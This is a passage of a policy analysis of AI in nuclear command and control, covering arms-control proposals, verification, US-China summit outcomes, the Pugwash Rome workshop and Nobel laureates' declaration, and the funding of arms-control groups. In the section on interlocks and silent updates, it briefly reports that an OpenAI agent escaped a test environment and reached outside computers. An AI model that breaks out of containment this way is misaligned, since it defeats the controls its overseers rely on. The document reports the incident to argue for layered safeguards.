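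Ending prompt retaliation is the only one of the five that would have protected the president in the invented crisis from almost any false alarm, whatever its cause. A leader who does not plan to fire before the first explosion can wait out the half hour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin makes the related point that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would have no need to launch on warning, but he takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles. Kimball's proposal also has the most serious drawback, because in a real attack the country might lose the missiles it had kept in their silos and have to rely on its submarines.

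The two texts differ in tone. In July Kimball wanted "enforceable and clear prohibitions", dismissed national policies and executive orders as too easy to change, and said the heads of AI companies could not be counted on. In September, writing after the Nobel laureates' appeal, he endorsed help from AI developers and spoke of technical talks. He also dropped the two July examples, which were the part a legislator could most readily have used, though this may have been to save space in an editorial.

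In the September text, Kimball also warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India launched "such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but does not name the site or the weapon. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case is at most evidence that such attacks risk nuclear retaliation.

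### Can anyone verify it?

Lin's doubts about verification apply to most of these proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also warns that countries may be unable to verify human control over one another's weapons. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former US nuclear war planner called unverifiable arms control "theater" and said he would negotiate only over what other countries can observe. But his list of red lines starts with a ban on autonomous authorization of strategic attacks, and a rival could observe compliance with that ban no better than it could see Kimball's disconnected cable.

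Lin himself gives the best reply. He thinks countries can reduce the risks of their own AI through self-restraint. Verification matters most when a country gives something up and fears that its rival will not, and it matters less when a country sets up a barrier against its own false alarms. If the United States makes a satellite crew confirm each warning, it is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not Russia does the same. Disconnection, audits and the confirmation rule are all barriers of this kind, so the United States could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

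The reply works less well for prompt retaliation and target selection, because military planners believe they gain something from both. In these two areas, a government would want assurance about its rivals, and regular reports would provide only a little. Kimball seems to recognize that hardware is much easier to count. The measure he explicitly describes as verifiable is a freeze on strategic launchers, which satellites can monitor. He puts the totals at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia and about 550 for China, including empty silos. The freeze would limit the arms race but would not restrict the software.

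### Uses of AI that might reduce the risk

Kimball wants to keep AI away from launch authority but does not propose removing it from early warning. Some analysts think restrictions like his could discard real benefits, but this objection is weaker than it seems because the benefits they describe are in early warning. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, list improved confidence in warnings among the opportunities that commercial technology offers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that AI could process satellite and radar data faster and so give leaders more time. The firebreak in the invented crisis is also compatible with AI in early warning, as long as people keep another way to check.

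The main dispute is over options and targets. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) agrees that humans must decide on nuclear use but wants planners to use AI to predict how an enemy would respond. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might estimate a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. He also wants a model to compare nuclear strike options after a Chinese first strike and find the one most likely to end the war. Kimball's proposed ban on "adaptive" targeting would rule that out.

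Peters has a point that officers without a model would still guess at China's reaction, perhaps with less care and with their own biases. A program that made them consider a nuclear response they had overlooked could prevent a disaster.

The percentages are the weak part of Peters's case because nobody can check them. A weather forecaster can compare hundreds of "10 percent" forecasts with how often it rained. No such record exists for nuclear strikes on Guam, so a model that gave 10 percent when the true chance was 40 percent would look as good as an accurate one. Lin gives this as a reason to avoid using AI to judge intent, since there are no clear facts to test its output against. Peters cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts, and he takes it as a warning against letting AI decide. It should also make him cautious about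 using AI to predict human behavior, though playing a leader in a game and predicting one are different tasks. He concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict better than people can, but he offers no evidence that it can.

The two positions conflict less if peacetime planning is considered separately from a war in progress. Months before any crisis, planners could run several models, argue over the results, and discard the numbers while keeping any scenario they had missed. During an attack nobody has time for this, and people may give a precise percentage more weight than it deserves. Kimball's ban is persuasive for a war in progress but probably broader than it needs to be for peacetime planning.

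### What the presidents took up

Kimball ended his editorial by urging Presidents Trump and Xi, who were about to meet in Washington, to open high-level talks on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported related proposals from other experts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and wanted a shared definition of meaningful human control so that the two governments could not use the same phrase for different practices. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems.

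The summit dealt with AI and nuclear arms, but apparently not with AI in nuclear command. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a dialogue on what the White House now calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. According to the Chinese summary, AI must stay under human control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), in War on the Rocks, compares this statement with the nuclear pledge of 2024 and notes that the arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification. Separately, Trump called for arms control talks among the United States, China and Russia, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in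 *Trump Advocates Arms Control Talks With China and Russia* (2026).

The incident channel might help if one country's software did something alarming and its government wanted to explain. It would not have helped in the invented crisis, because the Americans thought they were facing a missile attack and did not know it was an AI incident.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterward that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua reported more generally that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). As Bessent described it,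 the agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it requires no more of the human than earlier promises did. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Liang, the Firebreaks coordinator, covered the meeting for the Arms Control Association's journal in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He found no steps in the joint statement to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks, and the main points he reports do not include AI. He noted that Xi did not mention China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will join arms control talks. If China has relaxed that condition, the three governments could use the new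 dialogue to discuss AI in nuclear command.

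## July 2026: Pugwash's Rome workshop and the Nobel laureates' assembly

Kimball gave his July speech at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which Pugwash helped organize. More than 200 people attended the assembly on 14–16 July 2026 and issued a public declaration at the end. The day before it opened, Pugwash held its own workshop in Rome on the same subject for 20 specialists.

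### Twenty specialists in Rome

The specialists came from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry, according to Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*. They had four topics for the day: the general challenges of AI; its use in early warning, intelligence assessment and nuclear command; its use in arms control; and what people who govern AI could learn from the control of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Pugwash also wanted to discuss what it should do next. It describes the resulting report as a range of views, neither a consensus nor a policy, and its summary does not name the participants. As with the Arms Control Association's online workshops, readers cannot tell how many experts supported a given idea.

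The workshop's main finding was that humans can be in control in name only if AI selects the information, frames the options and leaves no time to think, much as Lin and Kimball had argued. The participants added that the person in control needs access to an independent assessment, as well as understanding, time and authority. The officers in the invented missile crisis had no independent assessment, because all three of their warnings came from one recording.

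The participants also doubted that AI would give leaders more time. Software can process a lot of data quickly, but someone then has to check the result. To use invented numbers, if officers need six minutes to assess a warning, software does it in one, and checking its result takes five, the officers save time only by skipping the check and trusting the software. This is a good reply, at least for missile warning, to the Federation of American Scientists' suggestion that faster processing could give leaders more time. It applies less to slower work. An analyst whose software has searched 10,000 satellite pictures for submarines can check the 30 it flagged and still save days, although the analyst won't see any submarines the software missed.

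Another worry was that human and machine weaknesses could reinforce each other. An analyst who already suspects an attack might ask a language model to list the signs of one, then feel more certain after reading the list without having learned anything new.

Workshop participants were more hopeful about arms control. AI could help inspectors analyze satellite images, identify possible nuclear tests and strengthen the chain of custody, the record of who has handled an item such as a dismantled warhead. It could also supplement inspections where a government restricts access. But a government can try to fool the software, so inspectors would need to know where the data came from and how uncertain the results are. Participants added that better tools cannot settle a dispute with a country that refuses to comply.

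The same tools could make nuclear forces easier to attack. Under a treaty, a government agrees beforehand what inspectors may see, but a rival with AI and enough satellites could learn far more without permission. An inspector mainly needs to know how many mobile missile launchers a country has, while an officer planning a strike needs to know where they are now. Week-old pictures would be good enough for the inspector but nearly useless to the officer, so a treaty could require a delay. But that delay wouldn't apply to pictures a country takes with its own satellites for its own use. A country that fears for its launchers may hide them, or feel pressure to use them early. The participants concluded that arms control should aim for predictability and restraint, and that more information doesn't always help.

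They also found a gap in knowledge between AI companies and governments. The companies increasingly shape how officials understand threats and which restraints officials consider realistic, but often know little about nuclear weapons. An engineer might not realize that a radar serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Officials need to better understand how companies build and deploy commercial AI. An official might buy a product without knowing that the supplier can replace the model inside it.

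### Interlocks and silent updates

Pugwash lists several measures that could reduce the risks: stronger authentication of orders and information, technical interlocks, failures that operators can see and manage, restrictions on silent software updates, agreements not to attack nuclear command systems, and more openness about what countries use AI for. Klare had already proposed the agreement on attacks, and the UN General Assembly had already asked for openness. The technical measures are newer, but Pugwash only names them, and much about how they would work remains to be decided.

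An interlock is a mechanism that blocks one step until another has happened. A microwave oven has one that keeps it from running with the door open. In nuclear warning, an interlock could prevent anyone from marking an attack as "confirmed" until a satellite ground crew had read its own sensor data and entered a code. The firebreak in the invented crisis was a procedure, which frightened officers can skip much more easily than an interlock.

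The same feature is a drawback in a real attack, because an enemy might destroy the ground station first and the interlock would then hold back a true warning. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist who attended the assembly, described the balance US forces try to keep between having the weapons always ready and ensuring that nobody ever uses them without authorization. An interlock favors the second goal. Its designers would have to decide what happens when the crew does not answer. They might allow a second, distant station to release the block, or allow officers to override it if they tell the president that they have no independent confirmation.

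A silent update is a software change that a supplier makes without telling users. Suppose officers have learned over two years that warnings scored below 80 percent confidence are almost always sensor faults. The supplier installs a newer model, and a fault that used to score 60 percent now scores 90. The screen looks the same, so the officers apply their old rule and mistake the fault for an attack.

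To prevent this, the military could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code calculated from the whole file. Any change to the file would change the code, and the computer would not run a version with the wrong code. Before approving a new version, engineers would test it on a fixed set of past false alarms and simulated attacks, compare its scores with the old version's, and tell the officers what had changed. The tests could still miss a change that affects only events outside the set. The rule would also delay urgent security repairs, a serious drawback because, as Dumbacher points out, AI has become very good at finding security flaws. A workable rule would probably let small repairs through quickly and require full testing for any change to the model.

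Of the two, the update rule looks easier to adopt. A defense ministry could write it into a purchase contract, which would bring it to the attention of the program managers whom Pugwash's 2025 working group wanted to involve. Both measures also have an advantage over assurances about how a model will behave. Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network, made this point in the network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and gained access to outside computers. He took the breach as a reason to build several layers of barriers around AI tools, though not as proof that a language model could get into nuclear command systems.

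The workshop participants thought no single treaty or institution could govern AI, because it has so many uses and private companies develop much of it. They preferred several layers of rules, from binding prohibitions to industry codes, that would cover the use of AI in weapons rather than all AI development. Lin had doubted that countries could verify agreements on AI in nuclear command. The participants accepted that verification would be difficult but said this should not delay agreement on simple norms, such as never letting AI make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

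### An assembly at the pope's summer residence

The larger meeting opened the next day at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. Its theme came from *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May encyclical (a letter of Church teaching) on human dignity in the age of AI. IPPNW, the physicians' group that had joined Pugwash for the 2025 webinar, initiated the assembly with the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, according to the Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) also credits a dozen other institutions and the Domus Communis Foundation. The foundation's president, Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, is a retired Vatican diplomat. The foundation served as the secretariat, according to Free Times' *Vatican Hosts Global Summit of Nobel Laureates,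 AI Experts and Former Leaders* (2026).

Pugwash reported in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* that it was one of the organizing partners. Its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, gave a keynote on the first day, and at least seven other people attended for Pugwash, including its Pugwash-Carnegie fellow. One of them, Tatsujiro Suzuki, sat on a panel with Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, according to APLN, an Asia-Pacific network to which both belong.

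Hallberg compared AI to nuclear fission, which produced medical treatments and energy as well as the bomb. In IPS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026), she urged governments to apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious danger before the evidence is complete. She counted the analysis of satellite images among the risky uses of AI in nuclear command, although she agreed with her workshop that AI could help monitor international commitments. These views are compatible because an inspector who misreads an image can ask for another, while a commander in a crisis may not have time to do so.

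Who came from the AI companies is less clear. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 20 "top AI leaders", including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Aaru, a start-up that uses AI to simulate human behavior. The Free Times article gave the same number before the assembly began, so it may come from the organizers' publicity. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), written for the Arms Control Association's journal with reporting by Kimball from Rome, also mentions experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. But Catholic Moral Theology's *Humanity stands at a defining moment in its history*, written by a participant, and Mares's *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'* name only DeepMind, Aaru and Anthropic. Researchers from DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute spoke on the first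 day, according to de Carvalho's *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si* (2026). None of these reports names the employees or describes them as speaking for their companies.

The participants attended eight panel sessions and split into ten working groups, which met twice. Miles Brundage, an AI policy expert, warned that speed and competition would make a loss of human control more likely. Another panel, on the moral challenges of AI and war, included the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines. Toni Erskine, who studies how AI changes decisions to use force, was also on the panel, according to *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*, a notice from her employer, the Australian National University.

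Dumbacher recalled that physicists, economists, peace campaigners and AI experts had trouble with one another's terminology. The nuclear specialists also had a long-standing disagreement. Some thought abolishing nuclear weapons was the only solution, even in the short term, while others, including Dumbacher, wanted to focus on reducing the risk of their use.

IPPNW wanted nuclear weapons abolished. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs its board, argued that this was necessary because militaries were already integrating AI into nuclear systems and the integration "cannot be reversed". That last claim is doubtful, since a military can remove a program or restore a separate display. It also conflicts with IPPNW's other aim at the assembly, which its *Nuclear Weapons and AI* describes as a "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons systems, because it would be too late for a firewall if the integration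 were irreversible.

### The Rome Declaration

On 16 July the assembly moved to Rome's city hall to launch its six-principle declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reported that more than a dozen laureates signed it there. They included Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

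| Principle | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Disarming the next arms race | Governments, AI developers and researchers should share the benefits of AI and hold back from its most destabilizing uses |
| Responsible development | Developers should publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability for them; nobody should let AI improve itself automatically without a way to monitor and halt it |
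| Responsible use | No automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon; a treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems; nuclear-armed states should conduct fail-safe reviews |
| Responsible governance | Governments and companies should make possible a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI |
| Responsible leadership | Young people should receive education and mentoring on nuclear weapons and AI |
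| Nuclear disarmament | States should negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons by an agreed date and meanwhile lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launch on warning |

The last principle combines abolition with nearer-term steps, so both sides of the nuclear argument got something they wanted. The proposed treaty is the most specific demand about AI in nuclear command, but its wording leaves a great deal open. Mares called it a treaty "banning artificial intelligence from nuclear launch systems", but the laureates asked only for a ban on reckless integration, and no government would admit to being reckless. The treaty may also not cover early warning, where many experts see the greatest danger, because the text refers to "command, control, and launch systems".

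The workshop could have helped here, because its participants had just listed conditions that would define "reckless." A treaty might, for instance, treat integration as reckless if the officer has no independent assessment of a warning or if a supplier can change the model without notice. The declaration shares the phrase "meaningful human control" with the workshop's report but includes none of these conditions.

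A fail-safe review is a more practical request. A government examines whether its safeguards would prevent unauthorized or mistaken use of its nuclear weapons, and it could start without waiting for its rivals. Gryazin suggested asking whether anyone could corrupt the data or the AI's output, who is responsible for each step, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. The declaration asks for reviews of "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI", which would be too narrow if reviewers took it literally, because the recording in the invented crisis came from a careless technician and the software didn't manipulate anything.

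The call to extend decision time needs similar work. For the United States, Dumbacher suggested requiring additional time for intelligence staff to validate the information before a president orders a first strike. She argued that a country able to retaliate after an attack can put accuracy ahead of speed. Her rule would not have helped the president in the invented crisis unless it also covered retaliation against an attack that the computers had reported but nobody had confirmed.

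### Small meeting, large meeting

A small private meeting should be better at working out details, because engineers and former officials can admit what they do not know and follow one question for an hour. Pugwash's workshop only partly did this. If the participants spent eight hours on four topics without a break, each person could speak for six minutes per topic, which is enough time to name an interlock but not to design one. The participants seem to have recognized the problem, since they advised Pugwash to move beyond broad studies and concentrate on practical proposals. Yet the options they identified for future work would all be large undertakings, and none is a proposal about nuclear command: an AI security summit, an international coordinating or standard-setting body, and a global industry association for AI safety.

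The assembly reached far more people. A pope, dozens of laureates and the film star Sharon Stone, an honorary peace ambassador, drew the general and religious press, which rarely covers NC3. David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, expected public pressure to change policy and thought young people would be "marching in the streets" if they understood the danger.

The attention came with a loss of focus. In the IPS report, for example, Muhammad Yunus talked about concentrated wealth and Maria Ressa about disinformation and the power of technology companies. Both subjects matter, but a reader wouldn't learn from the article what a government should change in its warning system. The declaration is similarly broad and covers nuclear command mostly in one of its six principles and a few phrases of another.

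Besides its public events, the assembly divided its 200 participants into ten groups of about 20, the size of the Pugwash workshop. Erskine's group discussed world institutions, AI regulation, international law and talks among the United States, Russia and China in two sessions. The groups therefore had even less chance than the workshop of working out a measure, and their results had to fit a short text that laureates in many fields would sign.

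The two meetings also took different positions on AI policy. The workshop advised against trying to regulate all AI development, while the laureates wanted a way to slow the most advanced development. These positions are compatible, because slowing a few companies is much narrower than regulating everything. But although Pugwash convened the workshop and helped organize the assembly, neither text makes clear whether Pugwash itself favors a slowdown.

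### Responses up to December 2026

Gryazin's commentary of 27 July, though mostly friendly, is the most detailed criticism of the declaration. He noted that the laureates' 2025 meeting in Chicago had produced more specific proposals on human control and decision time. That meeting ended with nine recommendations, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). He also thought the declaration combined nuclear weapons and AI even though they need different tools, because governments can count and destroy warheads, while AI is already part of intelligence work, planning and cyber operations. While slow treaty talks continued, he wanted states to exchange their rules on human control, give notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and agree how to communicate about AI incidents.

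A speaker at the assembly from CSET, a Georgetown University center on technology and security, thought the declaration mattered less than the discussion it might start. Brian Schmidt, a physics laureate who signed the declaration, told Clarke that bringing the groups together had "clarified the risk".

No nuclear-armed government seems to have taken up the proposed treaty or announced a fail-safe review in response. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September resembles one of Gryazin's suggestions, and in November the two presidents endorsed human involvement in major military operations. Nothing in the accounts of those meetings connects either step with Rome, and the two governments had been discussing human control since at least 2024.

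The AI companies do not appear to have responded officially either. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Clarke, they warned that they might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling its pace. The laureates had said something similar about self-improving AI two weeks earlier, but Clarke does not report that the signatories were answering them, and the passages she quotes are about AI research, not nuclear weapons. Dumbacher had expected some people in the industry to object to regulation, and the laureates' demand for legal liability would be an obvious target.

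The organizers kept the campaign open by inviting the public to sign through the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*. The workshop participants had encouraged Pugwash to do more, but on 24 November the newest AI items on its website were still its reports on the two July meetings. It may have continued its AI work in private, as it often does.

Another group of Nobel laureates was due to discuss AI in Rome from 2 to 4 December, at the 20th World Summit of Nobel Laureates for Peace, a separate series with its own secretariat. At the press conference beforehand, Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau warned that AI in the military operations of nuclear powers increased the risk of a catastrophic misjudgment, according to WLTV's *Preserving humanity in the age of AI*. The organizers planned to close the summit with two declarations,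 one from the laureates and one from the young participants.

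## Staff and money behind the AI work

In 2026 neither Pugwash nor the Arms Control Association appears to have had anyone working only on AI. A few people covered it alongside older subjects, and most of the money visibly linked to AI work came from one foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Stimson spends about eight times as much as the association, but its AI work is spread across several programs.

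The financial figures for the two Washington organizations come from Form 990s, the yearly public tax returns in which US nonprofits report revenue, spending and pay. The news organization ProPublica compiles them in *Arms Control Association* and *Henry L Stimson Center*. The figures for US Pugwash, from InfluenceWatch's *Pugwash*, stop at 2015. The international Pugwash organization doesn't seem to publish accounts.

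| | Arms Control Association | Stimson Center | Pugwash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue | $1.49 million (year to June 2025) | $14.9 million (2024) | US arm: $97,000 (2015); international body: unknown |
| Latest spending | $1.69 million | $13.7 million | US arm: $74,000 (2015); international body: unknown |
| People working on AI | Xiaodon Liang, Michael Klare | Cindy Vestergaard on AI and weapons of mass destruction; others in the Korea, cyber and foresight programs | Nicolas Ayala Arboleda, under project leader Götz Neuneck |
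| Training | Liang: doctorate in international relations; Klare: retired professor of peace and security studies | Vestergaard: political science | Ayala Arboleda: master's in politics and technology; Neuneck: physics |
| Other duties | Liang: nuclear policy, weapons budgets, Congress, Russia and China; Klare: board secretary, other new weapons, nuclear flashpoints | Vestergaard: distributed ledgers and other new technologies | Ayala Arboleda: effects of nuclear war, other new technologies, a consulting job; Neuneck: chairs the Pugwash Council |
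| Money that covers AI | $500,000 Carnegie project grant, shared with partners; Carnegie general support | Microsoft partnership, amount unpublished; a Canadian government commission for one memo | $500,000 Carnegie general support grant to the US arm |

### The people

In September 2026 the Arms Control Association listed ten staff, two visiting fellows and one adviser. The ten include the journal's editor, a designer, a finance officer and operations staff, so only about half work on policy. A year earlier, the association said it had "a dozen staff" in the program for its *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025). A research assistant and a junior fellow no longer appear on the list.

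The same program suggests that AI was a low priority. It lists AI last among six current aims, as one example of destabilizing new technology. The meeting's panels dealt with Iran, the nuclear arms race and public pressure for disarmament. That choice was reasonable with New START about to expire, but it shows how many urgent subjects a staff of twelve had to cover.

Liang, who coordinates the Firebreaks project, has enough work outside AI to fill a full-time job. The Arms Control Association's *Xiaodon Liang* lists his subjects as US nuclear weapons policy, the budget, arms control, and US relations with Russia and China, but not AI. The European Leadership Network's *Xiaodon Liang* adds emerging technologies, and says he also tracks US spending on strategic weapons and leads the association's work with Congress. These skills are useful for AI policy, since he is well placed to find the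 budget line for a new warning system and raise a concern about it with a congressional office. But he wrote his doctorate on the politics of arms industries in semi-industrialized countries, and he would probably need outside help to judge whether a supplier had tested a warning model properly.

Michael Klare has written about AI for the Arms Control Association since 2018. According to the association's page *Michael Klare*, his fellowship covers emerging technologies, nuclear flashpoints and making the association's material more useful to university teachers. He also writes regularly for *The Nation*. The association's tax returns for 2024 and 2025 show no pay for him. The returns are supposed to include everything an organization pays its officers, not just fees for board work, so he apparently works on AI for free. This gives the association an experienced writer at almost no cost,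 but less say over his time than it would have over an employee's.

In the endnotes to his July speech, Kimball thanked Liang and Klare for research that "very much informed" it. So the speech, the Firebreaks project and the earlier reports all depended heavily on the same few people. Nobody publishes how they divide their time. If, as a guess, Liang and Klare each spent half their working week on AI and Kimball spent a tenth of his, the association would have the equivalent of about one full-time person on it.

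Pugwash probably has less than that. On 24 June 2026, less than three weeks before the Rome workshop, Pugwash (2026) announced that Ayala Arboleda had joined its staff as the first Pugwash-Carnegie Fellow for Science and Security. He holds a master's degree in politics and technology from the Technical University of Munich and a bachelor's in international relations, according to the European Leadership Network's *Nicolas Ayala Arboleda*. He has published on post-quantum encryption, which is meant to protect data from future quantum computers. Pugwash says he focuses on how technologies such as space systems and quantum devices affect peace and war.

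The fellow is the only staff member named on either of the two projects in Pugwash's *Science and Security* program. Neuneck leads the project on emerging technologies and strategic stability, and Karen Hallberg leads the one on the effects of a nuclear war. Even if the fellow worked full time and gave half his week to emerging technologies, he would have to divide that half among AI, quantum technology, synthetic biology and new materials. AI may have had a larger share in 2026, because the program's recent activities include both July meetings.

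He also probably does not work full time. Pugwash announced that he "joins us as a senior consultant at Novaspace", a space consultancy, and the European Leadership Network lists his Pugwash and Novaspace jobs as current. Neither Pugwash nor the network gives his hours. Hallberg expects to appoint more fellows, which would help, particularly if one of them had a background in AI.

The published biographies of Liang, Klare and Ayala Arboleda do not mention training in machine learning, and no job title on the association's staff list refers to AI. Neuneck and Hallberg are physicists, so they can probably follow a technical paper more easily than most policy analysts, but that is different from having built or tested a model. Carnegie Corporation of New York writes in *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* that most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lack the "technical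 fluency" to assess how AI will affect deterrence, escalation and arms control.

### The grants

The association and Pugwash receive general support grants and project grants. They may spend a general support grant on any of their work, including rent and the salary of someone who covers four subjects. A project grant pays for one project and normally ends with it. Carnegie gives the association both kinds.

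| Funder and recipient | Awarded | Length | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation to the association | 2022 | 2 years | $650,000 | General operations |
| Carnegie to the association | June 2025 | 2 years | Not on the grant page | General support, including risks from "emerging technologies" |
| Carnegie to the association | September 2025 | 2 years | $500,000, shared with partners | Reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations |
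| MacArthur Foundation to US Pugwash | 2025 | 17 months | $45,000 | Young people's attendance at a conference in Japan |
| Carnegie to US Pugwash | December 2025 | 2 years | $500,000 | General support, with a mention of "advanced technologies" |

Only the September 2025 grant is specifically for AI. It was one of seven that Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded by competition, and was for the largest sum on offer, according to Carnegie's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Carnegie's *Arms Control Association* labels the grant "one time funding", so the association can't count on a renewal when it runs out in September 2027.

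The grant comes to $250,000 a year for two years, or about 15 percent of the association's annual spending. Two other organizations share the work and presumably the money. If the three split it equally, the association would have about $83,000 a year for all its project costs, including part of Liang's time, the tabletop exercises and travel.

One of those partners has changed. Carnegie originally named the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, which specializes in AI risk. The European Leadership Network now lists the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab instead of the center. The reason is unclear. The Berkeley lab studies technology and security, so the project may not have lost technical knowledge.

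General support matters more to the association's survival. Carnegie's grant page omits the amounts, and secondary sources differ somewhat. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, puts Carnegie's 2023 grants to the association at $825,000. Granted AI's *Arms Control Association*, which compiles foundations' tax filings, lists two general support payments for 2023, of $391,000 and $313,000. The $825,000 may be what Carnegie promised that year, while the payments may include an installment of an earlier grant. If the $825,000 was for two years and the 2025 renewal was similar, Carnegie's general support would be worth roughly $400,000 a year, nearly a quarter of the association's spending. The association could use some of it for AI work. Carnegie's descriptions of its 2023 and 2025 grants mention emerging technologies, which its description of the 2021 grant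 did not.

The association depends more on Carnegie than it once did because the MacArthur Foundation has left the field. MacArthur gave the association $1.2 million for three years in 2018, $400,000 for one year in 2021 and $650,000 for two years in 2022, according to the foundation's *Arms Control Association*. The last grant was worth about a fifth of the association's yearly spending. MacArthur's board concluded that it could no longer see a way to reach its goal of ending the production and stockpiling of weapons-usable nuclear material by 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. The foundation made $30 million in closing grants over three years. The Arms Control Association's *Honoring 25 Years on the Arms Control Front Lines*, a tribute to Kimball, complains of a "financial squeeze" on national security groups.

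Smaller funders cannot easily fill a gap of that size. The Prospect Hill Foundation's *2024 Grants* lists $75,000 in general support for the association, about four percent of its spending. The association also refuses US government money. This makes it easier for the association to criticize the Pentagon's use of AI, but rules out a source of funding that other policy organizations can use.

The association has run a deficit in each of the last four fiscal years. The deficit was under $20,000 in each of the first two, $228,000 in the year to June 2024 and $199,000 the year after. Contributions fell by about $242,000 between those last two years. The timing fits the end of MacArthur's support, although nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue when a funder promises it, so some of the later spending may have used money from an earlier year. In June 2025 the association had net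 assets of $1.32 million, equal to a little over nine months of spending. A deficit of $200,000 is manageable for several years, but it leaves little room for a new permanent post.

Pugwash's finances are harder to follow. The $500,000 grant went to US Pugwash, but Carnegie Corporation of New York's *US Pugwash* describes the work of the international conferences, so the US arm seems to channel American money to them. At $250,000 a year, the grant is more than three times what US Pugwash spent in 2015. Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) gives the grant's purpose as supporting leading scientists' research and diplomacy on nuclear dangers. The grant probably pays for the new fellow, since Hallberg thanked Carnegie for its support when she announced the appointment. The MacArthur Foundation's *U.S. Pugwash* lists $45,000 with no stated connection to AI.

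In 2015 US Pugwash was small enough to file a shorter version of the tax return. Nonprofits with at least $200,000 in revenue have to file the full form, so the Carnegie grant should lead to more detailed returns. Those returns might show how much money goes abroad and whether the US arm has its own employees.

### A salary line that fell by half

In the Arms Control Association's tax return for the year to June 2025, "other salaries and wages", which covers everyone except senior officers, came to $535,000, down from $1.03 million the year before. Total spending fell by only 7 percent, and the staff list did not shrink by nearly as much as the wage figure. The association reported 13 employees in its return for the year to June 2024, according to Siviq, a website that republishes tax data. In September 2025 it said it had a dozen staff.

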